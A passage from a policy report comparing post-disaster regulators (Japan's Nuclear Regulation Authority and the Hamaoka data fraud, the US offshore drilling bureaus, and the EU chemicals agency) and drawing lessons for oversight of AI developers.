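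NISA was slow to act even on cheap improvements. In February 2009 another ministry warned that emergency centres near nuclear plants could not keep out radiation. NISA had taken no concrete steps to install air filters by the time of the accident, when radiation made the centre near Fukushima Daiichi unusable.

This evidence meets more of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than most accusations do, because the commission also found intent. TEPCO had lobbied against new rules through the industry's federation, partly because it feared the rules would interrupt its operations and help people who sued it.

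The commission's explanations for the failure are hard to reconcile. In an introductory note, its chair, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed traits of Japanese culture. In its conclusions, reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission blamed the way Japan organised regulation. If Kurokawa was right, a new agency would probably repeat the old one's mistakes, since it would recruit from the same society and, as it turned out, largely from the same office.

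### A new authority with inherited staff

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened on 19 September 2012. It belongs to the Environment Ministry for administrative purposes, but the minister cannot direct its safety decisions. The prime minister appoints its chair and four commissioners to five-year terms, with parliament's consent, and cannot remove them for decisions the government dislikes.

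The commissioners depend on a secretariat, which began with fewer than 500 people, most of them from NISA. To stop these officials from favoring their old ministry, METI, the law forbids them to transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear power. This "no-return rule" allowed exceptions for the first five years, and it still lets officials move to parts of METI that don't deal with nuclear power. In 2022, former METI officials held all three of the secretariat's top posts. This may reflect METI's lasting influence, but they were also among the people with the most experience regulating reactors.

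In March 2014 the NRA absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a technical body that had supported NISA. The merger brought in around 400 people, many of them engineers and analysts, and the NRA now has about 1,100 staff. It therefore has much more in-house expertise than any of the AI offices.

The NRA also conducts most of its business in public. According to the minutes of an April 2021 session, its commissioners have regularly questioned the heads of the power companies since October 2014, in meetings whose minutes are published. The April 2021 session was with the president of Chubu Electric, the company whose data later turned out to be false.

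### Backfitting

Under the old system, stricter safety standards did not legally bind plants that already had a licence. NISA asked operators to check their older reactors against new guidelines, but the reactors kept running in the meantime, so operators could save money by delaying.

The 2012 law introduced backfitting, which requires existing plants to meet new standards or stop operating. The NRA's new standards, which took effect in July 2013, required operators to plan for larger earthquakes and tsunamis, install more backup power and prepare for severe accidents. Each operator had to show that its plant complied before restarting it.

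Backfitting, which applies new standards to existing reactors, made delay hurt operators instead of helping them. An idle reactor earns nothing, so an operator now loses money for as long as it argues with the NRA. However, only two of Japan's reactors were running when the standards took effect, and both stopped that September. So at first the NRA could enforce its standards just by withholding approval to restart, which takes less nerve than shutting down a working plant.

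### Stopping reactors

The NRA's first major use of its powers was against a government body. In May 2013 it barred the Japan Atomic Energy Agency from preparing its experimental Monju reactor for a restart, because the agency had failed to inspect around 10,000 components on time. Two years later the NRA advised the government to find another operator. The government couldn't find one and decided in 2016 to close the reactor.

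The Sendai plant in southern Japan was a better test of backfitting because its two reactors were already running again. The new standards required every plant to build a protected backup facility from which staff could keep control of a reactor after a terrorist attack, such as a plane crash. The original deadline was July 2018. When it became clear operators would miss it, the NRA gave each plant five years from the approval of its construction plans.

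In April 2019 three companies said they would miss the extended deadline, and the NRA refused to extend it again. The first extension had probably led them to expect a second. Kyushu Electric had to stop one Sendai reactor in March 2020 and the other in May, and could not restart them until late that year. There had been no attack or accident at the plant, so the NRA was enforcing a precaution against an event that might never occur.

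TEPCO was a harder company to confront. The state had taken control of it after the accident and needed its profits to help pay compensation. TEPCO estimated that restarting one large reactor would add around ¥100 billion to its annual profit. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the control room at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant, the largest in the world. Inspectors later found that TEPCO had also left broken intruder detectors without adequate substitutes. In April 2021 the NRA prohibited the company from moving fuel there, which amounted to an operating ban. It lifted the ban in December 2023, and one of the plant's reactors restarted in early 2026.

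The NRA's own conduct in this case was flawed. Its secretariat learned about the identity card within days but did not tell the commissioners until January 2021, apparently because officials thought the breach was minor. The commissioners could hardly have acted on it before then.

In November 2024 the NRA rejected a reactor under the new standards for the first time. Japan Atomic Power could not show that a fault near its Tsuruga 2 reactor was inactive, or that the fault did not run beneath the building. The operator has to show that a site is safe, so the NRA did not have to prove that the fault was dangerous.

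Japan Atomic Power had plenty of time to make its case before the NRA rejected Tsuruga 2. An NRA expert panel concluded in 2013 that there was an active fault under the reactor, but the company still applied for a review in 2015. In 2020 NRA staff discovered that the company had rewritten descriptions of rock samples in its documents, so the agency knew from then on that an operator might tamper with geological evidence. The review resumed after a long suspension.

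### Slow reviews

The NRA's official target for reviewing a reactor is two years. The first Sendai reactor got its main approval in about 14 months, but Tomari 3 in northern Japan took 12 years. By January 2021, nine reactors had completed all their reviews and inspections, according to the NRA's minutes. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that 15 reactors had restarted as of September 2026, compared with 54 reactors before the accident.

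Power companies and their political allies have long complained that reviewers keep asking for more and say little about what would satisfy them. The delays are expensive because Japan has had to import more fuel. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the accident discouraged people from heating their homes, and that this caused more deaths than the accident itself. Their study covered the whole shutdown, so it doesn't show how many of those deaths a faster NRA could have prevented, but it does show that keeping a reactor closed is not automatically the safe choice.

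The operators and the NRA are both responsible for the delays. Some operators submitted weak geological work and had to redo it, and some sites are difficult to assess. The NRA also has an incentive to be slow, because people would blame it for an accident but rarely blame it for high electricity bills. Public minutes don't remove that incentive, but they let outsiders see who is asking for what.

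The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends teams of foreign regulators to review national systems. Its 2016 mission to Japan praised the NRA's independence and its quick work on the new standards, but found the country's inspection rules too rigid and recommended that inspectors have free access to plants at any time. Parliament changed the law in 2017. When the team returned in January 2020, it found good progress, and the new inspection system began that April. A year later, the NRA used the system to rate Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's security failures at the most serious level.

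### The vote on reactor lifetimes

From 2012, the law overseen by the NRA limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. In 2022 the government decided to move the limit into an electricity law under METI and to let operators extend it by the time their reactors had spent idle during safety reviews. The NRA had to design new checks on ageing reactors to replace its control over the limit.

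The commissioners approved these checks on 13 February 2023 by four votes to one, although they usually decide unanimously. Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist in charge of earthquake reviews, objected that neither new scientific evidence nor a need for greater safety justified the change. He also pointed out that a longer review would now let an operator run an older reactor. Another commissioner, Tomoyuki Sugiyama, voted in favour but complained that outside deadlines had rushed the discussion.

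The majority had a reasonable defence. The NRA had said in 2020 that others should decide, as a matter of policy, how long the country uses reactors, and that its own job was to check whether each reactor was safe. Under the new system it examines a reactor after 30 years and at least every ten years after that, and can still stop one that fails. These checks may well protect the public better than a fixed limit on a reactor's life would.

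The process behind the decision is harder to defend. In December 2022 the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), an anti-nuclear group, revealed that secretariat officials had privately discussed the change with METI before the commissioners took it up. The no-return rule can stop an official from moving back to METI's nuclear offices, but not from talking to former colleagues. Judging by the vote, the commissioners were free to disagree with the government in public, but the government controlled the timetable.

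### The Hamaoka data

The Hamaoka plant is on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied for a review of reactor 4 in 2014 and reactor 3 in 2015. To pass, it had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience, which determines how strong the buildings and equipment must be.

Chubu told the NRA that it simulated each possible earthquake 20 times with different random numbers, then used the result closest to the average. But according to Chubu's own report of March 2026, from about 2012 its staff produced many sets of 20, for instance 100 sets, and chose one they liked. From 2018, for earthquakes where even the best set was unsuitable, they picked a convenient result from the whole collection, then chose 19 others that would make it look average.

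An invented example shows why the second method was worse. Suppose the simulations of one earthquake average 1,000 units of shaking, with a standard deviation of 120.

| Method | Shaking reported |
|---|---|
| Simulate 20 times and take the result closest to the average | About 1,000 |
| Make 100 sets of 20 and use the mildest set | About 930 |
| Pick a mild result from all 2,000, then choose 19 to match it | 800 or less |

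The first trick can lower the estimate only slightly, because the average of 20 results varies much less than a single result does. The second lets staff report almost any result in the collection. Chubu's March report did not establish how much the actual choices had lowered its estimates.

Staff turned to the second method after the NRA tightened its demands. In May 2018, reviewers told Chubu to consider a fault close to the plant and to assume that earthquakes could begin nearer the surface. They were therefore examining the geology seriously, and their questions would have made the plant safer if Chubu had answered honestly.

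From August 2018, employees repeatedly objected that the documents did not describe the real method. World Nuclear News reports that senior management dismissed whistleblowers' warnings in 2019 and 2021. AFP reports that the NRA accepted the company's estimate of 1,200 gal (a unit of acceleration) in September 2023. The minutes of that month's review meeting show that the commissioner in charge was Ishiwatari, who had voted against the government seven months earlier. A regulator can therefore be willing to resist political pressure and still not notice that a company is lying to it.

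### How the fraud came to light

In February 2025 an informant reported the fraud to the NRA through a legal channel for whistleblowers. The secretariat interviewed the informant and contacted Chubu in May. The NRA normally publishes its dealings with power companies, but it kept these confidential to protect the informant and the investigation, according to *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*.

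Chubu's engineers gave the NRA technical explanations at three meetings. At the fourth, on 30 October, NRA officials asked for the original reports from the contractor that had run the simulations. Within four weeks, the engineers told Chubu's compliance office that they could not reasonably explain what the reports contained. The company confessed to the NRA on 18 December and to the public on 5 January 2026.

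Two days later the NRA's chair, Shinsuke Yamanaka, said the agency would scrap the current review (Associated Press, *Japan’s nuclear watchdog halts plant’s reactor safety screening over falsified data*, 2026). Inspectors visited Chubu from late January. In July they reported that it had overwritten data after the investigation began, and Yamanaka said the NRA suspected a cover-up (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up*, 2026).

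Outside lawyers appointed by Chubu published their findings in September. They examined 225 suspect estimates and found false explanations, concealment or other misconduct in at least 208, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). There were too few records to judge the other 17. Jiji Press reported that the lawyers did not find that executives had ordered the fraud, but did find that they had berated staff over delays to the review from 2017 onwards. Staff came to withhold anything that might prompt more questions.

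In a column for the newspaper Sankei, the economic journalist Takaaki Ishii partly blames the NRA. He notes that, according to the lawyers, Chubu's staff thought the NRA was asking them to prepare for unrealistically strong earthquakes. The NRA may have asked for too much, but Chubu could have argued that openly, for instance when its president met the commissioners in a minuted public session in 2021. Staff had also begun choosing convenient sets by 2012, before the new standards existed, so strict reviewers cannot be the reason the fraud began.

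### Why the review had not found it

The NRA's reviewers questioned Chubu's assumptions but accepted its calculations without running the simulations themselves, a step engineers call a cross-check. At a parliamentary hearing on 24 November, the Communist lawmaker Kotaro Tatsumi cited the lawyers' finding that the people committing the fraud had feared a cross-check more than anything else. According to Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper, the lawyers also thought that cross-checks by the NRA would have prevented some of the fraud.

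A few independent simulations would probably have been enough. If Chubu had been honest, each would have been about as likely to show stronger shaking than Chubu's as to show weaker shaking. At even odds, the chance that simulations of ten unrelated earthquakes would all show stronger shaking is 1 in 1,024. That result would not have proved fraud, but it would have given reviewers a very good reason to ask for the contractor's reports.

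The NRA had the staff to do this, because in 2014 it absorbed the technical body that used to run independent calculations for NISA. In this respect the review was weaker than under the old system. The IAEA's missions of 2016 and 2020 both took place during the fraud, but they assessed laws and procedures and had no reason to recalculate the earthquake estimates for one plant.

Yamanaka told the hearing that the NRA would not introduce cross-checks but was considering whether to require operators to keep important data traceable, so that reviewers could follow a result back to its source. CNIC's *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data and how Chubu produced it, and traceability would make those checks easier.

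Traceability would work only if operators had to keep every simulation, including those they rejected. The contractor's reports omitted the results Chubu did not choose, which is one reason its March report left 77 of the 225 cases unclassified. A company that overwrites files during an investigation might also tamper with traceable records. Cross-checks avoid both problems because the regulator produces its own evidence. They take skilled people's time, and the NRA may worry about making slow reviews even slower, but checking a small random sample would take far less time than repeating everything.

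AI offices face the same problem if they accept developers' own test results. A developer could run a test for dangerous capabilities many times and submit only the most reassuring result. That result would be real, so even a careful reader might find nothing wrong with it.

### What Hamaoka has cost, and the position in 2026

Chubu withdrew both applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. No operator had previously withdrawn an application because of its own misconduct, according to Jiji Press, and Chubu would have to start over if it reapplied. The company expects a special loss of about ¥380 billion, mostly because the reactors' future is now so uncertain, and a record annual net loss, according to *Chubu Electric to Book 380-B.-Yen Special Loss after Data Scandal* (2026).

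This loss is far larger than a typical fine. It results from backfitting, because a reactor that cannot pass its review is worth very little. Yet for more than a decade the risk of such a loss did not deter Chubu's staff, probably because they thought nobody would find out. Hamaoka is also unlikely to benefit much from the new law on reactor lifetimes, which does not let operators add years lost through their own fault.

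The NRA has yet to punish Chubu. METI, the ministry that promotes nuclear power, acted first, issuing a business improvement order on 6 November. Xinhua reported on 1 December, citing Japanese media, that the NRA's secretariat had rated the violation at the most serious of four levels and that a sanction was likely by the end of the year.

The government's energy plan, adopted in February 2025, calls for maximum use of nuclear power. Hamaoka's withdrawal leaves 15 other reactors at various stages of the restart process, and the NRA is under pressure to deal with them faster.

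## The US offshore drilling regulator after Deepwater Horizon

Eleven months before the Fukushima accident, a well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico blew out. The explosion killed 11 people and destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig, and nearly 5 million barrels of oil leaked into the sea over three months. The US government broke up the agency that regulated offshore drilling, as Japan later did with its nuclear regulator, and gave responsibility for safety to a new bureau that inherited many of the old agency's staff. Unlike Japan's reform, which was written into law, the US reform rested on orders from a cabinet secretary, and another secretary reversed it in July 2026.

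### One agency for revenue and safety

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and regulated their safety. That share was one of the government's largest sources of non-tax income, and an official who delayed a well for safety reasons also delayed the income from it.

AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026) describes a 2008 report by Interior's inspector general, which found that employees had accepted gifts from energy firms, steered contracts to favoured clients, and had sex and used drugs with the firms' staff. Those employees mostly worked on selling the government's oil. But another report, in May 2010, found that some safety inspectors in Louisiana had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets. One had inspected four of a company's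 platforms while negotiating a job with it, and had reported no violations.

*Oil and Gas Management* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarises two reports on deeper problems that investigators found after the blowout. Some environmental staff said managers had changed or played down their findings to speed up drilling. The agency's guidance on investigating accidents lacked detailed requirements for gathering evidence, and its use of warnings and fines was weak.

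A presidential commission traced most of the mistakes at the well to bad management by BP and its contractors, but also faulted the government's oversight. It recommended an independent safety agency whose director would serve a fixed term. Congress never created one. The Interior Department instead split MMS by order, moving revenue collection to a separate office in 2010. In October 2011 it gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) and safety to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). Both bureaus still answered to the same assistant secretary.

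### Judging how a company manages risk

Under a rule that Interior issued in 2010, every offshore operator must run a Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). The operator must identify what could go wrong on its platforms, write procedures, train its workers and have the system audited. MMS had encouraged such systems for years without requiring them. Deepwater Horizon showed why equipment checks were not enough. The crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was leaking, and MMS's rules did not require the test.

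A SEMS resembles an AI developer's safety framework because the company writes it, and the regulator has to judge whether it is adequate and whether the company follows it.

Suppose an inspector finds that a pressure sensor on a platform does not shut off a pump when it should. In a traditional inspection, the inspector compares the sensor with a checklist, issues a citation and can shut down the pump or the whole platform. An inspector judging management also has to ask why the company had not found the fault itself. If a supervisor kept postponing the test to avoid stopping production, replacing one sensor will not help much. Finding the reason takes interviews and maintenance records, and two competent inspectors might disagree about it.

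BSEE piloted this broader kind of inspection, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017). The pilot was meant to add several days of scrutiny to the usual annual inspection at the riskiest platforms.

| Inspection | What inspectors examine | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Annual, deep-water platform | All required safety components | About 100 work hours |
| Pilot, high-risk platform | Selected aspects of how the company manages safety | 500–600 work hours |
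| "Blitz" | One kind of equipment, such as cranes, at about 50 platforms | 2–3 hours per platform |

One official gave the figures for both annual and pilot inspections, and the pilot's total includes time spent designing the inspection, so later ones might have been quicker. But at 550 hours each, the 20 or so a year that BSEE originally planned would have taken as many hours as 110 annual inspections of deep-water platforms.

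BSEE could not free up that time by skipping annual equipment inspections at safer platforms, because the law required one at every facility. The law set no deadline for judging management. MMS had struggled to meet the inspection requirement before the accident, when it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. It had sometimes tested only a sample of components, until Interior's lawyers decided that sampling did not satisfy the law.

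Training did little to prepare inspectors for the newer task. According to Petroleum News, GAO's *Oil and Gas Oversight* (2016) criticised BSEE for having no proficiency exams or certification for them. BSEE had six full-time training staff, while the bureau that oversees drilling on land had 59.

Hiring was also difficult. GAO had earlier reported a wide gap between federal and industry pay for petroleum engineers and geologists, and many offices worried about losing staff to companies. *Inspector (Offshore Well Operations and Safety)* (2026), a June job advertisement from the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, offered $58,193 to $92,541 a year and listed vacancies in five Gulf districts.

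### Old procedures in a new bureau

BSEE began a restructuring in 2013 to fix problems that had persisted after the break-up of MMS. GAO's 2016 report found that most of them remained. Over 13 months, GAO reviewed BSEE's policies, plans and contracts, and interviewed BSEE officials at headquarters and in all three regions, as well as other agencies and two industry groups.

More than five years after the blowout, BSEE was still investigating accidents under MMS policies from 2003 to 2010, which the earlier reports had criticised. These policies assigned a board to spot trends in accidents, but the board had stopped operating after Deepwater Horizon. BSEE's managers at the time had thought it enough to archive the accident reports. A newer policy conflicted with the older ones on who should choose the members of an investigation panel. Headquarters and the regions also could not agree on which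 minor accidents to investigate, which delayed a replacement policy.

BSEE had no clear criteria for using its penalties either. It had placed only two operators on performance improvement plans since 2012. The law required it to review its maximum fine every three years, but it went nearly five years without a review and did one only after GAO asked. The maximum was $40,000 a day per violation, while BP had been paying about $500,000 a day to lease the Deepwater Horizon. An order to stop production was a much more serious threat than a fine, as it was for Japan's reactor operators.

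BSEE had made its regional environmental staff report to a division chief at headquarters so that managers who wanted more drilling could not overrule them. In the most direct reversal, the deputy director put the staff back under the regional directors in February 2015. BSEE's main restructuring plans did not discuss the change, and even the division chief did not know the reason for it.

The same division had money it was not using. In the Gulf region, 8 of its 22 funded posts were vacant at the end of the 2014 financial year because the deputy director had not authorised hiring. Staff there completed less than 33 percent of desk checks of companies' environmental compliance (the target was 100 percent) and less than 1 percent of on-site checks (the target was 10 percent). By the end of the 2015 financial year, BSEE had accumulated $7.1 million in unspent environmental funds.

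Senior officials told GAO that BSEE's leaders had never approved the 2011 report that recommended a larger environmental staff. They had no plans to fill the vacancies in the field and intended to move most of the environmental staff to headquarters. This is the strongest evidence in either GAO report that leaders were holding a reform back, because BSEE was falling far short of its own targets while it left the money unspent. The decisions may still have been sincere judgements about how to organise the work.

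Interior neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations in 2016. It accepted that BSEE needed documented policies and procedures, and described the move towards national programmes as a large cultural change. It also said that having regional environmental staff report to headquarters had made some problems slower to solve. GAO replied that BSEE had provided no evidence of this during the audit.

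### The failed pilot

BSEE's plan for riskier platforms depended on a formula from Argonne National Laboratory, a government research centre. In outline, it was:

risk score = (sum of five indicators) × number of components on the platform

The indicators covered a platform's size, number of drilling slots, and recent violations and accidents. Regional officials told GAO that these indicators left out much of what they looked for. For example, an operator near bankruptcy may cut spending on maintenance, but the formula ignored bankruptcy and changes of ownership. It also treated a violation that had shut down a platform the same as one that had led to a warning.

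BSEE's written method required staff to consider other information alongside the score, but a regional official said headquarters relied heavily on the score alone. Three of the five platforms chosen for the pilot were idle, so nobody inspected them. In the first inspection, team members had not been told their responsibilities, and officials described the exercise as a failure that produced few, if any, results. The company never received a report. Headquarters then asked regional staff to plan the second inspection, which went better.

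Interior responded that regional managers had been involved throughout and that a pilot was supposed to reveal problems. It sent emails to GAO as evidence of the managers' involvement. The emails showed that regional officials were still asking how the formula worked in early 2015, more than two years after headquarters had told them about it. When the officials then raised objections, headquarters replied that it had validated the formula and that changing it would make it less effective. GAO concluded that the emails supported the regional officials' account.

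After the pilot, BSEE adopted a proposal from regional staff to bring back blitz inspections, which MMS had used before the accident. BSEE also scaled back its plans for the longer inspections to no more than five platforms a year.

The field staff were probably objecting in good faith, not just resisting a new task until they got their old one back, because their objections were specific, made in writing and accompanied by an alternative. Blitz inspections also let BSEE reach many more platforms, but they check equipment, so they could not replace what the pilot was supposed to add. Headquarters had ignored the people who knew the platforms, which made the newer kind of inspection look worse than it needed to.

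### Distrust between headquarters and the field

BSEE's headquarters was new, while many regional staff had worked for MMS, so headquarters and regional staff had few existing relationships. In a 2015 planning document, BSEE acknowledged a lack of trust and respect among its headquarters, regions and districts. Officials gave GAO several examples of how this distrust had grown. In one, headquarters did not tell the Gulf region that it was advertising two jobs there to manage the SEMS programme, although the region already had an office doing similar work.

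Some regional officials also feared that managers could use BSEE's internal misconduct investigator to retaliate against staff. The director or deputy director had initiated eight of the 34 investigations in the investigator's log, and three of those eight had not gone to the independent inspector general. These numbers do not show retaliation, but unclear rules about who controlled the investigator made the fear harder to dispel.

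The problem looks milder in staff surveys than in the interviews. In 2015, 43.7 percent of BSEE's respondents were satisfied with the information they got from management, compared with 46.8 percent across the federal government. The evidence that distrust was unusually high therefore comes mostly from what officials told GAO and from BSEE's own documents. Regional officials had an interest in blaming headquarters, although the emails support their account of the pilot.

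BSEE's leaders also did poorly at measuring their own performance. From 2014 onwards they tried three times to develop performance measures, but by the end of 2016 they had put none into use. Interior told GAO that a baseline report completed in November 2016 was the first step, an account that left out the earlier attempts.

One weakness of GAO's reports is that auditors often judge an agency by whether it has written policies, which is an unreliable guide to how well it works. The evidence about empty posts, missed checks and the pilot is more persuasive because it concerns what people did. A 2017 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which BSEE paid for, was more favorable. According to Petroleum News, the academy thought BSEE had already addressed four of GAO's recommendations and should remain independent. But BSEE had told the academy's team to concentrate on headquarters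 and documents, so the team was poorly placed to check what field staff said.

### Whether drilling became safer

The Gulf has had no comparable blowout since 2010, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. Suppose an accident that large used to happen once every 40 years on average. The chance of 16 years without one would be about 67 percent if nothing had changed, and about 82 percent if the reforms had halved the risk.

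Smaller accidents happen more often, but their numbers also depend on how much companies drill, how deep the water is and how fully companies report accidents. A 2012 platform explosion killed three workers, and BSEE cited four companies for 40 violations. In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the industry and its regulators had made real but uneven progress since 2010.

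BSEE could have learned more if it had analysed its own records. One proposed measure would have tested whether fines deterred later violations, but officials told GAO that the bureau issued too few fines to measure this. The bureau also had nobody to look across its accident reports for patterns that might have warned of a large accident.

Some enforcement problems have persisted since then. GAO later urged Interior, in *Offshore Oil and Gas*, to better enforce deadlines for removing old wells and platforms, which can leak or collapse in storms.

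### The well control rule

In April 2016, six years after the blowout, BSEE issued a rule on keeping wells under control. Much of it concerned blowout preventers, the stacks of valves on the seabed that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency. The blowout preventer on Deepwater Horizon's well had failed. The rule set stricter standards for these devices and required outside experts approved by BSEE to verify them.

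The Trump administration revised the rule in May 2019. Interior argued that the changes removed unnecessary burdens without reducing safety, and BSEE said that it had left 274 of the 342 original provisions unchanged. But some provisions matter far more than others. Companies still needed independent verification, for instance, but BSEE no longer had to approve the verifiers. This saved the bureau work but gave it less control over the people whose judgement it relied on. In 2023 the Biden administration tightened parts of the rule again, including by giving companies 90 days instead of 120 to start investigating equipment failures.

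The same bureau enforced three versions of the rule in seven years because the elected government changed, not because its staff became more or less competent. The core of the 2016 rule survived, probably in part because companies had already bought equipment to meet it.

In August 2026 Interior also proposed loosening the Obama-era rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic, according to *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules* (Schuler, 2026).

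### The end of the separation

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, an order that merged BSEE and BOEM. One agency with one director is again responsible for both leasing and safety, although revenue collection remains separate. The existing safety rules, including those on SEMS and blowout preventers, stay in force. The merger is legally complete but will take months to carry out, and the director has until April 2027 to settle the agency's structure.

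In his order, Burgum argues that the two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that companies' operational failures, not any organisational deficiency at MMS, caused the 2010 disaster. The first argument is reasonable, since the industry's trade association also complained of delays and inconsistent decisions, and GAO's findings show that separation alone had not made BSEE effective. The second is too generous to MMS. Companies did cause the blowout, but the presidential commission also criticised the government's failure to oversee them, and Interior's own investigators found that the push for drilling had affected MMS's environmental work.

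Senior Democrats asked GAO in July to investigate whether the merger would weaken safety oversight, according to EIN Presswire's *Ranking Members Heinrich and Huffman Lead Call for Investigation*. The same director now has to meet the administration's goals for more drilling and decide when to delay drilling for safety. A recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska's Cook Inlet (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

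The loss of staff may matter more than the merger. BSEE's budget held steady at $220.4 million in the 2024 and 2025 financial years (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that the two bureaus' combined workforce had fallen from 1,500 under Biden to about 1,000, and that the administration wanted to cut it to 874. The new agency also has to oversee seabed mining. In autumn 2025, BSEE's head of safety in Alaska warned colleagues that the office had too few people even for existing operations, according to *Federal safety regulator warns his office can't keep up* (Bikales, 2026). Interior said it had not authorised the warning.

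The agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, held the post only briefly. In August, Patteson (2026) reported in *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* that Giacona would leave at the start of September for Halliburton, which had cemented the Deepwater Horizon well. The move will not help the agency persuade people that it is independent, though it does not show that Giacona favoured the industry while in office.

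Burgum's order also requires the director to expand and modernise inspections and to report on progress within a year. Interior already counts more than 12,000 inspections a year at nearly 1,300 structures. A smaller staff could maintain that number by shortening each visit, and would probably cut reviews of company management first, since these can take hundreds of hours.

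## The European Chemicals Agency and safety files submitted by companies

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which opened in Helsinki in 2007, judges most chemicals from safety files written by the companies that sell them, whereas an inspector of offshore platforms can examine the equipment directly. For years it accepted the great majority of these files without reading them closely, and many turned out to lack important data.

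### Completeness and compliance

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law (*Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006*, 2006), created ECHA. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with ECHA before selling it. The registration file describes the substance's properties and uses and explains how to handle it safely. Companies that sell more must report more tests, and companies that sell the same substance normally share one set of data. Chemicals already on the market had registration deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018, with the largest volumes first.

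Every file goes through a completeness check, which confirms that the company has filled in the required sections and paid the fee. The law does not allow the agency to judge the data's quality at this stage. Software did almost all of this work until 2016, when staff began checking parts of some files by hand. According to ECHA's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the agency received 13,978 new or updated files in 2025 and checked 31 percent of them by hand. It sent 639 requests for corrections and refused 151 registrations because of missing data or unpaid fees.

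In a compliance check, ECHA's scientists judge whether the contents of a company's safety file are good enough. *Article 41 Compliance check of registrations* (2007) originally required ECHA to check at least 5 percent of the files in each volume band. It gave ECHA 12 months from the start of a check to draft a decision demanding any missing information.

Suppose a company sells 1,200 tonnes of a solvent a year and has to show whether it harms unborn children. The company submits an old study of a similar chemical instead of testing the solvent, with two paragraphs arguing that the result applies to both. Toxicologists call this read-across, and REACH allows it if the justification is good enough. The file passes the completeness check because every section has something in it. But a toxicologist who reads the study notices that the body turns the solvent into a substance that the similar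 chemical never produces. The comparison is therefore invalid, and ECHA demands a new study because the file contains no usable evidence about unborn children.

A company that fails the completeness check cannot sell its product, but one that fails a compliance check can usually keep selling while it argues with ECHA and runs the tests. A chemical company with a weak file therefore has an incentive to prolong the dispute, whereas Japan's reactor operators lost money for as long as their safety reviews lasted.

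### What German scientists found in the files

The best evidence on the quality of the files comes from Germany, where the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency examined more than 3,800 of them, all for chemicals sold in volumes of at least 100 tonnes a year.

The reviewers began with 1,932 files from the 2010 deadline, which covered chemicals sold in volumes of 1,000 tonnes or more. They spent five months checking these by hand for seven important properties, such as toxicity to reproduction, according to ECHA's *Quality observations on dossiers* (2015). They rated each entry as compliant, non-compliant or, if they could not reach a conclusion, "complex". Most of the complex entries relied on read-across or on an argument for leaving a test out, according to BMUV's *REACH Compliance*. In a second report with the same title, Springer, Müller and colleagues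 (2017) therefore examined such arguments in 1,814 files.

For these high-volume chemicals, BfR found that about a third of the entries met the requirements and another third lacked important data. The scientists could not determine whether the rest complied. The results were similar for chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, with an average of 31 percent of entries compliant, 24 percent non-compliant and 31 percent complex, according to the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020).

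CIRS Group's *Nearly Half of REACH Dossiers Possibly Non-compliant* warns that these percentages describe entries, not whole files. Suppose 32 percent of entries fall short on each of eight properties. If the same files fail every time, the share of files with at least one gap could be as low as 32 percent. If the gaps were scattered at random, it would be about 95 percent (1 − 0.68⁸). The actual share is probably between these two figures.

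ECHA's own statistics look worse but are harder to interpret. In 2018 it asked for more information in 211 of 286 evaluations, or 74 percent, according to Assent's *Report Finds Majority of REACH Registrations Missing Data*. But ECHA mostly picks files because it suspects a problem. ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* reports that it chose files that year mainly because of concerns about a substance's hazards or people's exposure to it. A high failure rate among suspicious files shows that ECHA is good at choosing them, but is weak evidence about the others. The German figures are a better guide because the scientists did not select files on suspicion. For chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, their combined results came from a subset of 500 files that Assent describes as randomly chosen.

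The German results caused a political row in October 2018. Two members of the European Parliament called the affair "Europe's chemical dieselgate" in an article listed in Food Packaging Forum's *Many REACH registrations non-compliant*. The comparison with Volkswagen goes too far, because Volkswagen hid its cheating in software. ECHA, or anyone else with the expertise and time to read the chemical companies' files, could have seen many of the gaps in them.

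### Industry's reply

Industry representatives replied that many of the gaps were disputes over test methods or came from attempts to avoid testing on animals. This objection has some merit. REACH allows companies to test on vertebrate animals only as a last resort, and according to BfR, companies departed from the standard tests in 50 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the property. A file's rating therefore often depended on whether a scientist accepted the company's argument for departing from them. Germany's chemical industry association, VCI (2015), noted in its response to the first results that the authorities had yet to analyse the complex cases in depth.

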